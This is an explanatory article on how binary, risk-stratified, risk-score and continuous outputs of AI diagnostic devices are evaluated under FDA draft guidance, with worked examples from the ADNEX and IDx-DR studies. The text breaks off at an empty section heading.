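# Choosing performance metrics for AI diagnostic devices: binary, risk-stratified, risk-score and continuous outputs

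## Four kinds of diagnostic output and how they are tested

An AI diagnostic device is software that takes data about a patient, such as a scan, a heart tracing or a set of blood results, and produces a finding relevant to diagnosis. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, and a company that wants to sell one usually has to show the agency how well it performs. Companies do this with performance metrics, which are numbers or graphs that compare the device's findings in a group of patients with the best available determination of the truth. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses 32 metrics for models that predict a probability of disease, and other kinds of output need other metrics.

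### One patient, four reports

Take an imagined program that reads electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) to find people whose hearts pump weakly. Cardiologists describe pumping by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves it with each beat. Let "disease" here mean an ejection fraction below 40%. The program's designers could have it report the same 62-year-old woman in any of these ways:

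- as a binary output: weak pumping detected;
- as a risk-stratified output: high risk, the top group of three;
- as a risk score: a 69% probability that her ejection fraction is below 40%;
- as a continuous output: an estimated ejection fraction of 37%.

Suppose a cardiologist then measures her heart with ultrasound and gets 42%. The binary report was a false alarm, and the estimate of 37% was five percentage points too low. The probability of 69% can't be judged from her result alone, because about 31 of every 100 patients with that score should turn out not to have the disease, and she may be one of them. Testing it requires results from many patients. The same is true of the "high risk" label, which also has no number attached until somebody counts how many people in the group are ill.

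Risk scores and continuous outputs are easy to confuse, especially when both are percentages, as they are here. A risk score is the chance that a patient has a condition. A continuous output estimates a quantity that has a true value in its own units and that a second instrument can also measure. An estimate can be converted into a chance only if the spread of its errors is also known. For example, if the true ejection fractions of patients with an estimate of 37% follow a bell curve centered on 37%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of six percentage points, then 69% of those patients have a true ejection fraction below 40%.

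Cut-offs alone can turn a score into groups or a yes or no, but the 69% can't be recovered from the word "detected", so it matters which form the clinician sees. FDA's *Evaluation Methods for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* includes the way a device presents its output among the factors that determine which metric suits it. If the program computes a probability internally but the screen shows only "detected", the clinician acts on a binary output, and good metrics for the hidden probability don't show how good the displayed answer is.

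### The list in the FDA draft

This four-way division follows Appendix C of FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document for companies preparing submissions to the agency. The appendix pairs each output with metrics:

| Output | Metrics in Appendix C | What they describe, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Sensitivity, specificity, positive and negative predictive values, positive and negative likelihood ratios | How often the device is right among the ill and the healthy, how far to trust each answer, and how strongly it shifts the odds of disease |
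| Risk-stratified | Pre-test and post-test risks, likelihood ratios | How common disease is before the test and within each group |
| Risk score | Calibration plot, ROC curve, decision curve analysis; for biomarkers, the predictiveness curve | Whether the probabilities are right, whether ill patients rank above healthy ones, whether acting on the score does more good than harm, and how risk spreads over a population |
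| Continuous | Mean absolute error, root mean squared error, scatter plot, Deming regression, Bland-Altman analysis | How far the device's estimates lie from another method's measurements, and in what pattern |

FDA's wording is less clear than the table. FDA introduces the list by distinguishing three kinds of output, "binary, polychotomous, or continuous" (polychotomous means having several categories), but then gives four entries. The entry for risk scores describes an output that evaluates disease risk "with a continuous score", and the last entry opens with "continuous score" and no further description. The reader has to infer that the last entry means a physical or physiological quantity. The inference seems safe, because the entry's metrics include agreement methods, which compare two measurements of the same thing, and because elsewhere in the draft FDA mentions devices "estimating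 defined measurements otherwise performed by accepted reference methods". But a company that took the label literally could apply agreement methods to a risk score and get badly misleading results. In a Bland-Altman analysis of probabilities against outcomes coded 0 and 1, even a model whose probabilities were perfectly correct would appear to miss by 0.31 or 0.69 on every patient with a score of 69%.

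The ambiguity looks like an editing accident. Two years earlier, Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), who all worked at FDA's device centre, had published almost the same list in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*. Their entry for risk scores used the name "risk score output" and the phrase "a continuous probability", which kept it distinct from the entry below it. The 2025 version dropped the name, replaced "probability" with "score", and added mean absolute error and root mean squared error to the last entry. FDA does not cite the paper in Appendix C, so the evidence that its list derives from the paper is the matching text, which is extensive. Besides the list, both documents contain nearly the same passage on repeated measurements, and both use an invented pair of skin-disease apps, A and B, that differ only in how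 readily they reject poor photographs.

FDA writes that different metrics "are possible", but it does not rank the metrics within an entry or advise what to do when two of them conflict. Van Calster and colleagues are more prescriptive about predicted probabilities. Of the many measures and plots they list, they consider four essential to report.

The guidance is still a draft. FDA issued it on 7 January 2025 and asked for comments within 90 days. Later that year, MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that the agency had put it on its B-list of documents to finish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it was now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. No report of a final version had appeared by 5 December 2026. Any final version may have a different title, because under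 an executive order FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Even a final version would not bind companies or the agency. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

### What a study has to supply

Every metric in the table requires a study in which each patient has both a device result and a reference standard result. FDA defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present. For a suspected tumour, that might be a pathologist's examination of the removed tissue. For a continuous output, the reference is a measurement, like the ultrasound in the example above. Even the best available method can be wrong. Where the reference is expert opinion, the experts often disagree, which FDA researchers single out as a particular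 difficulty for AI devices. An ultrasound reading also has some error, which may account for part of the five-point gap between 37% and 42%. To keep one result from influencing the other, FDA recommends masking, which means that whoever determines the reference result does not know the device's result, and whoever uses the device does not know the reference result.

Prevalence is the share of patients in the tested population who have the condition. It is also called the pre-test risk, because it is the best guess at a patient's risk before the device gives a result. It depends on the setting as much as on the disease. Weak hearts, for example, are far more common among patients at a heart clinic than among people screened at work. Researchers can also set the prevalence by recruiting equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and developers sometimes train models on such a mix. Chen and colleagues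 warn that validation data should mirror the real population, where the disease may be rare, and that the probabilities from a model trained this way will then be too high on average.

A model also tends to perform better on patients who resemble those it learned from. Internal validation tests it within the same population, for instance on a randomly chosen part of the database that the developers held back. External validation uses patients from a different place, period or setting. Chen and colleagues describe a dataset in which one instrument took all the images of diseased patients and left an identifying label on each. A model could learn to detect the label instead of the disease. Testing it on a random part of the same database would not reveal this, because those images would carry the label too, but testing it on images from another hospital probably would. For the test to be valid,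 the developers must also freeze the model beforehand so that they cannot adjust it in light of the results.

### Confidence intervals and performance goals

Suppose the electrocardiogram program flags 90 out of 100 patients who really have weak hearts. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it calls positive, is 90% in this sample. Another hundred patients would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around the estimate, using a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ patients, one common choice is Wilson's formula, with $z = 1.96$:

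$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 90 out of 100 the interval runs from 83% to 94%. For 900 out of 1,000 it shrinks to between 88% and 92%.

A company sets a performance goal in advance, say a sensitivity of 85%, and the study typically succeeds if the lower limit of the confidence interval is above that goal. Both of the studies just described found a sensitivity of 90%, but the smaller one fails because its lower limit is 83%, while the larger one passes. For a metric where low values are good, such as average error, the upper limit must be below the goal. FDA considers it generally unacceptable to base the main analysis on the estimate alone, because that ignores chance variation in the sample. If the lower limit must exceed 85%, a device whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% would pass only about 2.5%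 of the time.

Small studies often fail this rule even when the program's true sensitivity is above the goal. If the true sensitivity is 90%, a study with 100 diseased patients will clear the 85% goal only about one time in three. Raising that chance to 80%, a figure Chen and colleagues give as an example of reasonable planning, takes roughly 360 diseased patients. At a prevalence of 5%, a team that recruited every patient who came in would need to test about 7,200 people to find that many. Study teams therefore look for places where the disease is common.

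Ten tracings from each of 100 patients provide less information than single tracings from 1,000 patients, because tracings from the same patient resemble each other. An analysis that treats them as independent will usually produce a confidence interval that is too narrow. FDA asks companies to account for this correlation.

A confidence limit does not show whether the goal was demanding, and FDA's appendix gives no figure for the goal. Almost any device will pass if the goal is low enough. Testing a comparator on the same patients gives some protection. The comparator can be a clinician, another validated device, or the standard of care. Using the same patients matters because one group's cases may be harder than another's. Chen and colleagues had called such a comparator "often very useful", whereas the 2025 draft describes the comparison as "always" taking place.

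### The ADNEX validation

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors outside oncology centres can use the estimate to decide whether to refer her to one, and surgeons at those centres can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Its developers built the model on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study, transIOTA, tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, a prevalence of 49%. The recruitment periods do not overlap, so the validation is external at least in time.

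Van Calster and colleagues calculate all 32 of their measures on the transIOTA data. Many of these measures have no simple formula for a confidence interval, so the researchers use the bootstrap. A computer draws 894 women at random from the 894 in the study, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so some women appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the measure on this sample and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the 1,000 results forms the interval.

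Van Calster and colleagues count ADNEX as predictive AI, a term they use for any model that estimates the probability that a person has or will develop a condition, whether it uses regression or deep learning. ADNEX is a regression model with no neural network. It weights a patient's characteristics, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. The type of model hardly matters for the choice of metrics, because the metrics are calculated from each woman's predicted probability and her actual diagnosis.

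ADNEX produces a risk score, which can be converted into a binary output with one cut-off or into risk groups with several. It cannot be converted into a continuous output, because malignancy is not measured in units. The share of positive results that are correct depends on prevalence, which was 49% among these 894 women, so that share can be expected to differ in a clinic where a smaller proportion of tumours are malignant. Van Calster and colleagues have published the predicted risk and outcome for every woman in the study, along with their code, so anyone can try the calculations.

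## Binary output: sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

A common cut-off for turning ADNEX's probability into a yes or no is 10%. Van Calster and colleagues applied that cut-off to the 894 women in transIOTA, counting a probability of 10% or more as high risk, and compared the answers with the diagnoses:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
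| Low risk (under 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Four proportions follow from these counts:

- sensitivity: the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, or 95%;
- specificity: it cleared 296 of the 460 benign tumours, or 64%;
- positive predictive value (PPV): 414 of the 578 high-risk results were right, or 72%;
- negative predictive value (NPV): 296 of the 316 low-risk results were right, or 94%.

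The 95% confidence intervals are fairly narrow. The widest, for specificity, runs from 60% to 69%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the true diagnosis, which is still unknown when the model is used. A woman with a high-risk result wants to know how likely she is to have cancer, which is the PPV. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider predictive values more practical. However, predictive values vary between clinics.

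### The same model where cancer is rarer

Almost half of the women in transIOTA had a malignant tumour. If ADNEX had the same sensitivity and specificity at a clinic where only 5% of tumours are malignant, then among 10,000 women it would flag 477 of the 500 with cancer and miss 23. Of the 9,500 women without cancer, it would classify 6,113 as benign and flag 3,387. The PPV would be 477 out of 3,864, or 12%, with about seven false alarms for every cancer found.

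For any prevalence $p$, the calculation is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

When $p$ is small, false positives among the many healthy people tend to outnumber true positives, so the PPV depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. At 5% prevalence, raising ADNEX's sensitivity to 100% would increase its PPV from 12% to only 13%. Raising its specificity from 64% to 95% would increase the PPV to 50%.

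The NPV, by contrast, rises from 94% to 99.6%. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because 95% of the women at this clinic have a benign tumour and a program that declared everyone low risk would have an NPV of 95%.

If a company has recruited extra patients with the disease, the PPV in its study's table doesn't reflect the PPV in real clinics. The company can get a usable figure by calculating PPV from the study's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence where it means to sell the device, provided sensitivity and specificity are the same there.

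### How ill the patients are

Sensitivity and specificity measured in one group of patients may not hold in another. A device usually detects advanced disease more easily than early disease, so its sensitivity depends on how severe the cases are. Its specificity depends on how many of the people without the disease have other conditions that resemble it. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns about studies that compare very healthy people with severely ill ones and leave out the cases in between, which are usually the hardest to diagnose. This causes spectrum bias, which makes the test look better than it will be in use.

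The trial of IDx-DR shows roughly how large the effect is. The program checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness, and gives its answer without a clinician looking at the images. To test it, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017. IDx, the company that makes the program, paid for the study.

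Practice staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took the pictures. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote, without knowing the program's results, and their grading was the reference standard. A person counted as diseased if at least one eye had retinopathy worse than mild, or macular oedema (swelling in the central part of the retina). An outside firm kept the software locked throughout. Partway through, as the protocol allowed, the team began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar because they were more likely to have the disease.

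The main analysis covers 819 people, leaving out 33 whose photographs the program rejected for poor quality and 40 who had no complete reference grading. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The published headline sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%) differ slightly because they come from a statistical model that also corrects the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk people.

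Of the 198, 38 had a form of the disease that threatened their sight, and the program caught 37 of them, or 97%. It caught 136 of the other 160, or 85%. With the same error rates in each group, its sensitivity would be 91% in an eye hospital where half of the cases were sight-threatening. Specificity was higher in people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest this is because younger retinas often have a shiny surface layer, which the program can mistake for signs of swelling.

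An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop, including a laboratory sample that was probably less representative and a difference in the reference standard. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same images that the program received, so disease outside the frame could not lower its measured sensitivity. In the trial, experienced photographers took the reference photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina.

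The performance goals were 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The trial met both, with lower confidence limits of 81.8% and 88.3%. The abstract gives the goals as 85% and 82.5%, but these were the alternative hypotheses, the true performance the team assumed when planning the study. If the goal for sensitivity had been 85%, the trial would have missed it. The trial still met both actual goals when the team assumed that the program was wrong about all 40 people without a complete grading, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%.

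In the trial's table, the PPV is 73% (173 of 238). In the whole group, 24% had the disease, compared with 19% of the 500 analysed participants whom the team had recruited without selecting for high blood sugar. At a prevalence of 19% and with the corrected specificity, the PPV would be about 69%.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the images. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* reports that the maker now sells it as LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's report that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

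### Later retinal studies, and why one figure is not enough

Developers have since tested similar programs on far more people. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) tested a competing program, EyeArt, on images from 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 primary care clinics. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites another evaluation of EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme, where its sensitivity was 95.7% for retinopathy that needs referral. The same paper also cites ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which an autonomous program raised the share who completed screening to 100%.

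Several newer studies closely follow the IDx-DR design. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study for which the maker of IDx-DR enrolled patients at eight primary care practices in 2023. It tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye instead of two. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective studies of a program called AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. These studies used the same target, retinopathy worse than mild in people without an earlier diagnosis.

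Sensitivities of 95.7% and 87.2% do not show that EyeArt is the better program, because the patients, images and graders all differed. Van Calster and colleagues advise against comparing models across datasets like this. The 95.7% also comes without a specificity. A program that flagged 95.7% of patients at random would have the same sensitivity, with a specificity of 4.3%. FDA states that a test whose sensitivity equals one minus its specificity has no diagnostic value, because ill and healthy people are equally likely to test positive. It therefore recommends presenting sensitivity and specificity together.

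### Why accuracy misleads

Reporting a single number is still tempting, and the most familiar one is accuracy, the share of all patients whom a test classifies correctly. For ADNEX it is 710 out of 894, or 79%. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many people are ill and how many are not:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + \text{specificity} \times (1 - p)$$

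If few people are ill, the first term hardly counts.

*Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (Orozco-Romero, Pariona-Torres and Cornejo, 2026) reviews 47 studies of AI and type 2 diabetes. One of the models it lists, from *Learning from the machine* (Riveros Perez and Avella-Molano, 2025), has an accuracy of 84.97%, a sensitivity of 11.62% and a specificity of 98.08%. The model uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict diabetes from age, waist size, diet and similar information in survey data on 29,509 American adults. People counted as diabetic if they said a doctor had told them they had diabetes or were borderline.

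Those three percentages are consistent only if about 15% of the people tested had diabetes, or about 152 in a group of 1,000. The model would correctly identify 18 of them, miss 134 and wrongly flag 16 people without diabetes. It would be right about 850 people, compared with 848 for a program that classified everyone as not having diabetes.

Riveros Perez and Avella-Molano acknowledge the low sensitivity but argue that the high specificity makes most of their models valuable for early screening. This is hard to accept because screening is meant to find people with the disease, and the XGBoost model misses seven out of eight of them.

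Their results also include a support vector machine, another kind of model, which had by far the lowest accuracy of the five at 62%. Its reported sensitivity is 59%, its specificity 84% and its PPV 95%. These figures are consistent only if about 85% of people were "positive", so the row almost certainly has the two classes swapped. With the classes corrected, the model found 84% of the people with diabetes and correctly ruled it out in 59% of those without, so it was probably the best of the five at finding diabetes despite its low accuracy.

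The same thing happened in *Machine learning for predicting diabetes risk in western China adults*, which compared seven models. Logistic regression had the highest accuracy, 92.6%, but found only 7.5% of the people with diabetes. XGBoost had an accuracy of 83.1% and found 81.8%. The published percentages imply a prevalence of about 7.4%, so classifying everyone as non-diabetic would again have matched the highest accuracy, at about 92.6%.

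### Other single-number summaries

Researchers who know about this problem often use one of four other summaries. The table gives the value of each for ADNEX in transIOTA, for ADNEX at the imaginary clinic with 5% prevalence, and for the XGBoost diabetes model in the American survey. TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

| Summary | Calculation | ADNEX, 49% prevalence | ADNEX, 5% prevalence | Diabetes model |
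|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Youden index | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Matthews correlation | correlation between answers and diagnoses | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Balanced accuracy and the Youden index carry the same information on different scales. A useless test scores 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second. Their advantage is that prevalence does not enter the calculation, and they readily reveal the diabetes model's flaw. Their weakness is that they count a percentage point of sensitivity the same as a percentage point of specificity. Among 10,000 women at 5% prevalence, one point of sensitivity is five cancers and one point of specificity is 95 false alarms, so both measures give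 a missed cancer 19 times the weight of a false alarm. In transIOTA, with nearly equal numbers of malignant and benign tumours, the two errors get about equal weight, even though the harm of missing a cancer doesn't depend on how many other women in the clinic have one.

Some researchers also use the Youden index to choose a cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues reject this practice because the choice should rest on medical consequences. Orozco-Romero and colleagues label the diabetes model's results "Youden threshold", but the results cannot come from that cut-off. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without it, is 0.82. Any model with that AUROC must have a cut-off at which the index reaches at least 0.39, and the reported figures give 0.10. The figures more likely come from the default cut-off of 50%. Riveros Perez and Avella-Molano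 say that moving from that default to the Youden cut-off improved sensitivity.

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it is low if either of them is low. It is attractive when disease is rare because a model can't get a high F1 by calling everybody healthy. But F1 ignores true negatives. Correctly classifying another 10,000 healthy people would leave it unchanged, although a diagnostic test is meant in large part to spare healthy people treatment. F1 also depends on which group counts as "positive". If benign tumours count as positive instead of malignant ones, ADNEX's F1 in transIOTA falls from 0.82 to 0.76, though no patient's result changes. F1 may be more defensible where true negatives can't be clearly counted, as when software marks individual lesions on a scan. Van Calster and colleagues leave that case open.

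The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a test unrelated to the disease, and swapping the positive and negative labels doesn't change it. It is close to 1 only if sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values are all high, so some researchers consider it the most comprehensive of these summaries. But it changes with prevalence, as the fall from 0.62 to 0.27 shows, and it's hard to explain to a doctor what 0.62 means for a patient.

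All five summaries also have a more serious flaw. They can give a model a better score when its probabilities are wrong than when they are right, and statisticians call such measures improper. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate this with ADNEX, whose probabilities were too low on average for the women in transIOTA. The researchers corrected the probabilities statistically and applied the 10% cut-off again. Their percentages imply that missed cancers fell from 20 to 7 while false alarms rose from 164 to 269, which is about eight more false alarms for each additional cancer found. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts up to nine, so by that standard the corrected model was slightly better. Yet accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69, the Youden index from 0.60 to 0.40 and the MCC from 0.62 to 0.48, and balanced accuracy and F1 fell as well.

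Van Calster and colleagues advise against all five. Sensitivity and specificity, or PPV and NPV, are technically improper too, and the researchers accept them only in pairs, to add description alongside better measures. Their advice concerns models that output a probability. An evaluation of a device that shows only a yes or no has to rely more on the two pairs. FDA's 2025 draft is consistent with the advice against the five summaries, since its list for binary outputs includes none of them.

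### Percent agreement

All of these metrics require the study team to know who is ill. Sometimes no reference standard exists, or a company has compared its device only with an older device. The 2007 guidance sets out an order of preference. A company should use a reference standard if there is one. If testing everyone with it is impractical, the company can apply it to a well-chosen subset of patients and adjust the estimates statistically. If there is no reference standard, a panel of experts may be able to construct one from clinical criteria before anyone analyses the new test's results. FDA asks for percent agreement only when none of these options is possible.

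The arithmetic is the same as for sensitivity and specificity, with the older test in place of the truth. Positive percent agreement is the share of the older test's positives that the new test also calls positive. Negative percent agreement is the corresponding share of its negatives. FDA insists on the different names because the older test makes mistakes of its own. The agency illustrates this with invented results for 220 people, whose true condition is known to the reader but would not be known to the company:

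| New test | Older test | People | Ill | Not ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The older test is positive in 44 people, and the new test is also positive in 40 of them, a positive percent agreement of 91%. The negative percent agreement is 171 out of 176, or 97%. The new test's true sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86%, and its true specificity is 99%. The tests agree on 211 people and are both wrong about seven of them. Where they disagree, the new test is right eight times out of nine, but all nine disagreements count against it in the agreement percentages. For example, its negative percent agreement is lower because it caught five ill people whom the older test missed.

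Agreement also changes with prevalence. If the study had included four times as many people without the condition, and both tests' error rates had stayed the same, the positive percent agreement would have dropped from 91% to 77%. The result also depends on which test's positives are used as the denominator. Using the new test's 45 positives gives 89% instead of 91%, so FDA asks companies to state which calculation they made. The agency also discourages reporting overall agreement alone, for much the same reason that accuracy misleads. In another of its examples, two tests agree on 96.5% of people, although the new test is positive for only 68% of those who tested positive on the older one.

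Some investigators give a third, better test to the people on whom the first two disagree, then use the results to correct the table. FDA rejects this practice, known as discrepant resolution. It assumes that the first two tests are right whenever they agree, so the seven shared errors remain, and it can only raise the apparent agreement. In the example, overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, but it would also rise if the disagreements were settled by tossing a coin. FDA recommends that companies instead report the original table, a description of the older test, and both percentages with their confidence intervals.

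## Risk-stratified output: likelihood ratios and the risk in each group

ADNEX's PPV was 72% in transIOTA but would be 12% at the imagined clinic with 5% prevalence. A likelihood ratio separates the evidence a result provides from the prevalence of the disease. It is the share of diseased patients who get the result divided by the share of non-diseased patients who get it.

Likelihood ratios can describe a binary result, but they are most useful for a device that sorts patients into several risk groups. Sensitivity and specificity require a single cutoff between positive and negative, and a device with four groups has three cutoffs. A study can instead calculate one likelihood ratio for each group.

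### From pre-test to post-test risk

A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of disease, not the probability. Odds are the number of people with the disease divided by the number without it, so a risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 20/80, or 0.25. Risk equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.25 correspond to a risk of 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

The rule for updating follows from Bayes' theorem, which revises a probability in light of new evidence. Write $D$ for having the disease, $\bar D$ for not having it, and $R$ for the device's result. Then

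$$P(D \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(R)}, \qquad P(\bar D \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid \bar D)\,P(\bar D)}{P(R)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(R)$:

$$\frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(\bar D \mid R)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\bar D)} \times \frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R \mid \bar D)}$$

On the left are the post-test odds. On the right are the pre-test odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

A binary test has two results and so two ratios:

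$$\text{LR}+ = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}, \qquad \text{LR}- = \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

For ADNEX with the 10% cut-off, LR+ is 95.4% divided by 35.7%, or about 2.7, and LR− is 4.6% divided by 64.3%, or about 0.07. At the clinic with 5% prevalence, the pre-test odds are 5/95, or 0.053. A high-risk result raises the odds to 0.14, a risk of 12%, as before. A low-risk result lowers them to 0.004, a risk of 0.4%.

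The American Academy of Family Physicians' tutorial *Likelihood ratios, predictive values, and post-test probabilities* offers a scale for judging likelihood ratios. A ratio above 10 is a "large and often conclusive" increase in the likelihood of disease, 5 to 10 is a moderate increase, and 2 to 5 is a small one. Ratios below 1 mirror these, with anything under 0.1 counting as a large decrease. By this scale, ADNEX is much better at ruling cancer out than at ruling it in. However, whether a high ratio is conclusive depends on the patient's risk before the test, because a ratio of 10 raises a 50% risk to 91% but a 1% risk to only 9%.

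### One ratio for each group

Suppose a device sorts patients into several groups. If group $i$ contains $d_i$ of the study's $d$ diseased patients and $h_i$ of its $h$ non-diseased patients, its likelihood ratio is

$$\text{LR}_i = \frac{d_i / d}{h_i / h}$$

and the post-test risk in the study is $d_i/(d_i + h_i)$. The table applies this to an invented study of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. The last column uses the same ratios to work out the risks where prevalence is 5%.

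| Group | Diseased | Non-diseased | Likelihood ratio | Post-test risk, 20% prevalence | Post-test risk, 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 400 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 30 | 240 | 0.5 | 11% | 2.6% |
| High | 60 | 110 | 2.2 | 35% | 10% |
| Very high | 100 | 50 | 8 | 67% | 30% |

The very high group contains half of the patients with the disease and a sixteenth of those without the disease, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the pre-test odds of 0.25 by 8 gives odds of 2, or a probability of 67%, which matches the 100 diseased patients out of 150 in the row.

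If the top two groups are merged into one called "positive", the new group contains 160 of the 200 diseased patients and 160 of the 800 others. Its likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, and its post-test risk is 50%. That risk is too high for the 170 patients from the high group and too low for the 150 from the very high group. Merging can also change treatment. At 5% prevalence, the merged group has a risk of 17%, while the very high group alone has a risk of 30%. If a treatment is worth giving at a risk of 20% or more, a doctor who sees all four groups will treat the very high group, but a doctor who sees only "positive" will treat nobody.

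AAFP advises against merging groups for this reason. The same argument counts against grouping at all, since every group mixes patients whose risks differ. Chen and colleagues defend groups because validating a full risk score takes many patients and a lot of analysis, and because they think a few groups with well-measured risks often make a model's clinical use clearer.

### What a sound stratification has to show

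The risk should rise at every step from the lowest group to the highest, but it may not, even in a useful test. In one of AAFP's examples, a pneumonia score that runs from −3 to 5, the likelihood ratio is 12 at a score of 3 and 14 at 4, but only 9.3 at 5. Too few patients at the top of the scale is a more plausible explanation for this drop than a real fall in risk, and a scale with fewer steps would have been safer.

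The confidence intervals also have to be narrow enough to tell the groups apart. The usual 95% interval for a group's likelihood ratio is

$$\text{LR}_i \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_i} - \frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{h_i} - \frac{1}{h}}\right)$$

In the invented study, the confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 1.7 to 2.9 for the high group and from 5.9 to 10.8 for the very high group. In a study a tenth of the size with the same proportions, the intervals would be 0.9 to 5.2 and 3.1 to 20.8. These overlap, and the first includes 1, so the smaller study could not rule out that a "high" result carries no information.

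Because $1/d_i$ and $1/h_i$ dominate the formula, the smaller of a group's two counts largely determines how precise its likelihood ratio is. This is a particular problem for the lowest and highest groups, which are the most likely to change what a doctor does. A good device puts few diseased patients in the lowest group and few healthy ones in the highest, so a study that is large enough overall can still have too few patients in these cells.

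Finally, the team has to freeze the boundaries between groups, along with the rest of the model, before the test. Otherwise it can raise the top boundary slightly to exclude a few healthy patients who happened to score high, which will improve the top group's likelihood ratio. The gain would probably vanish in the next set of patients.

Researchers sometimes summarise categories with overall agreement or with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

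$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Both measures compare two sets of labels on the same scale. A four-group device and a yes-or-no diagnosis have different scales, so the researcher must first merge the four groups into two. If the top two groups of the invented study count as "positive", agreement with the diagnosis is 80%, chance agreement is 61% and kappa is 0.49. Suppose instead that the top two groups had the same risk, with 85 of 170 patients diseased in one and 75 of 150 in the other. Agreement and kappa would not change, although the line between "high" and "very high" would no longer separate patients by risk.

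### The Sepsis ImmunoScore study

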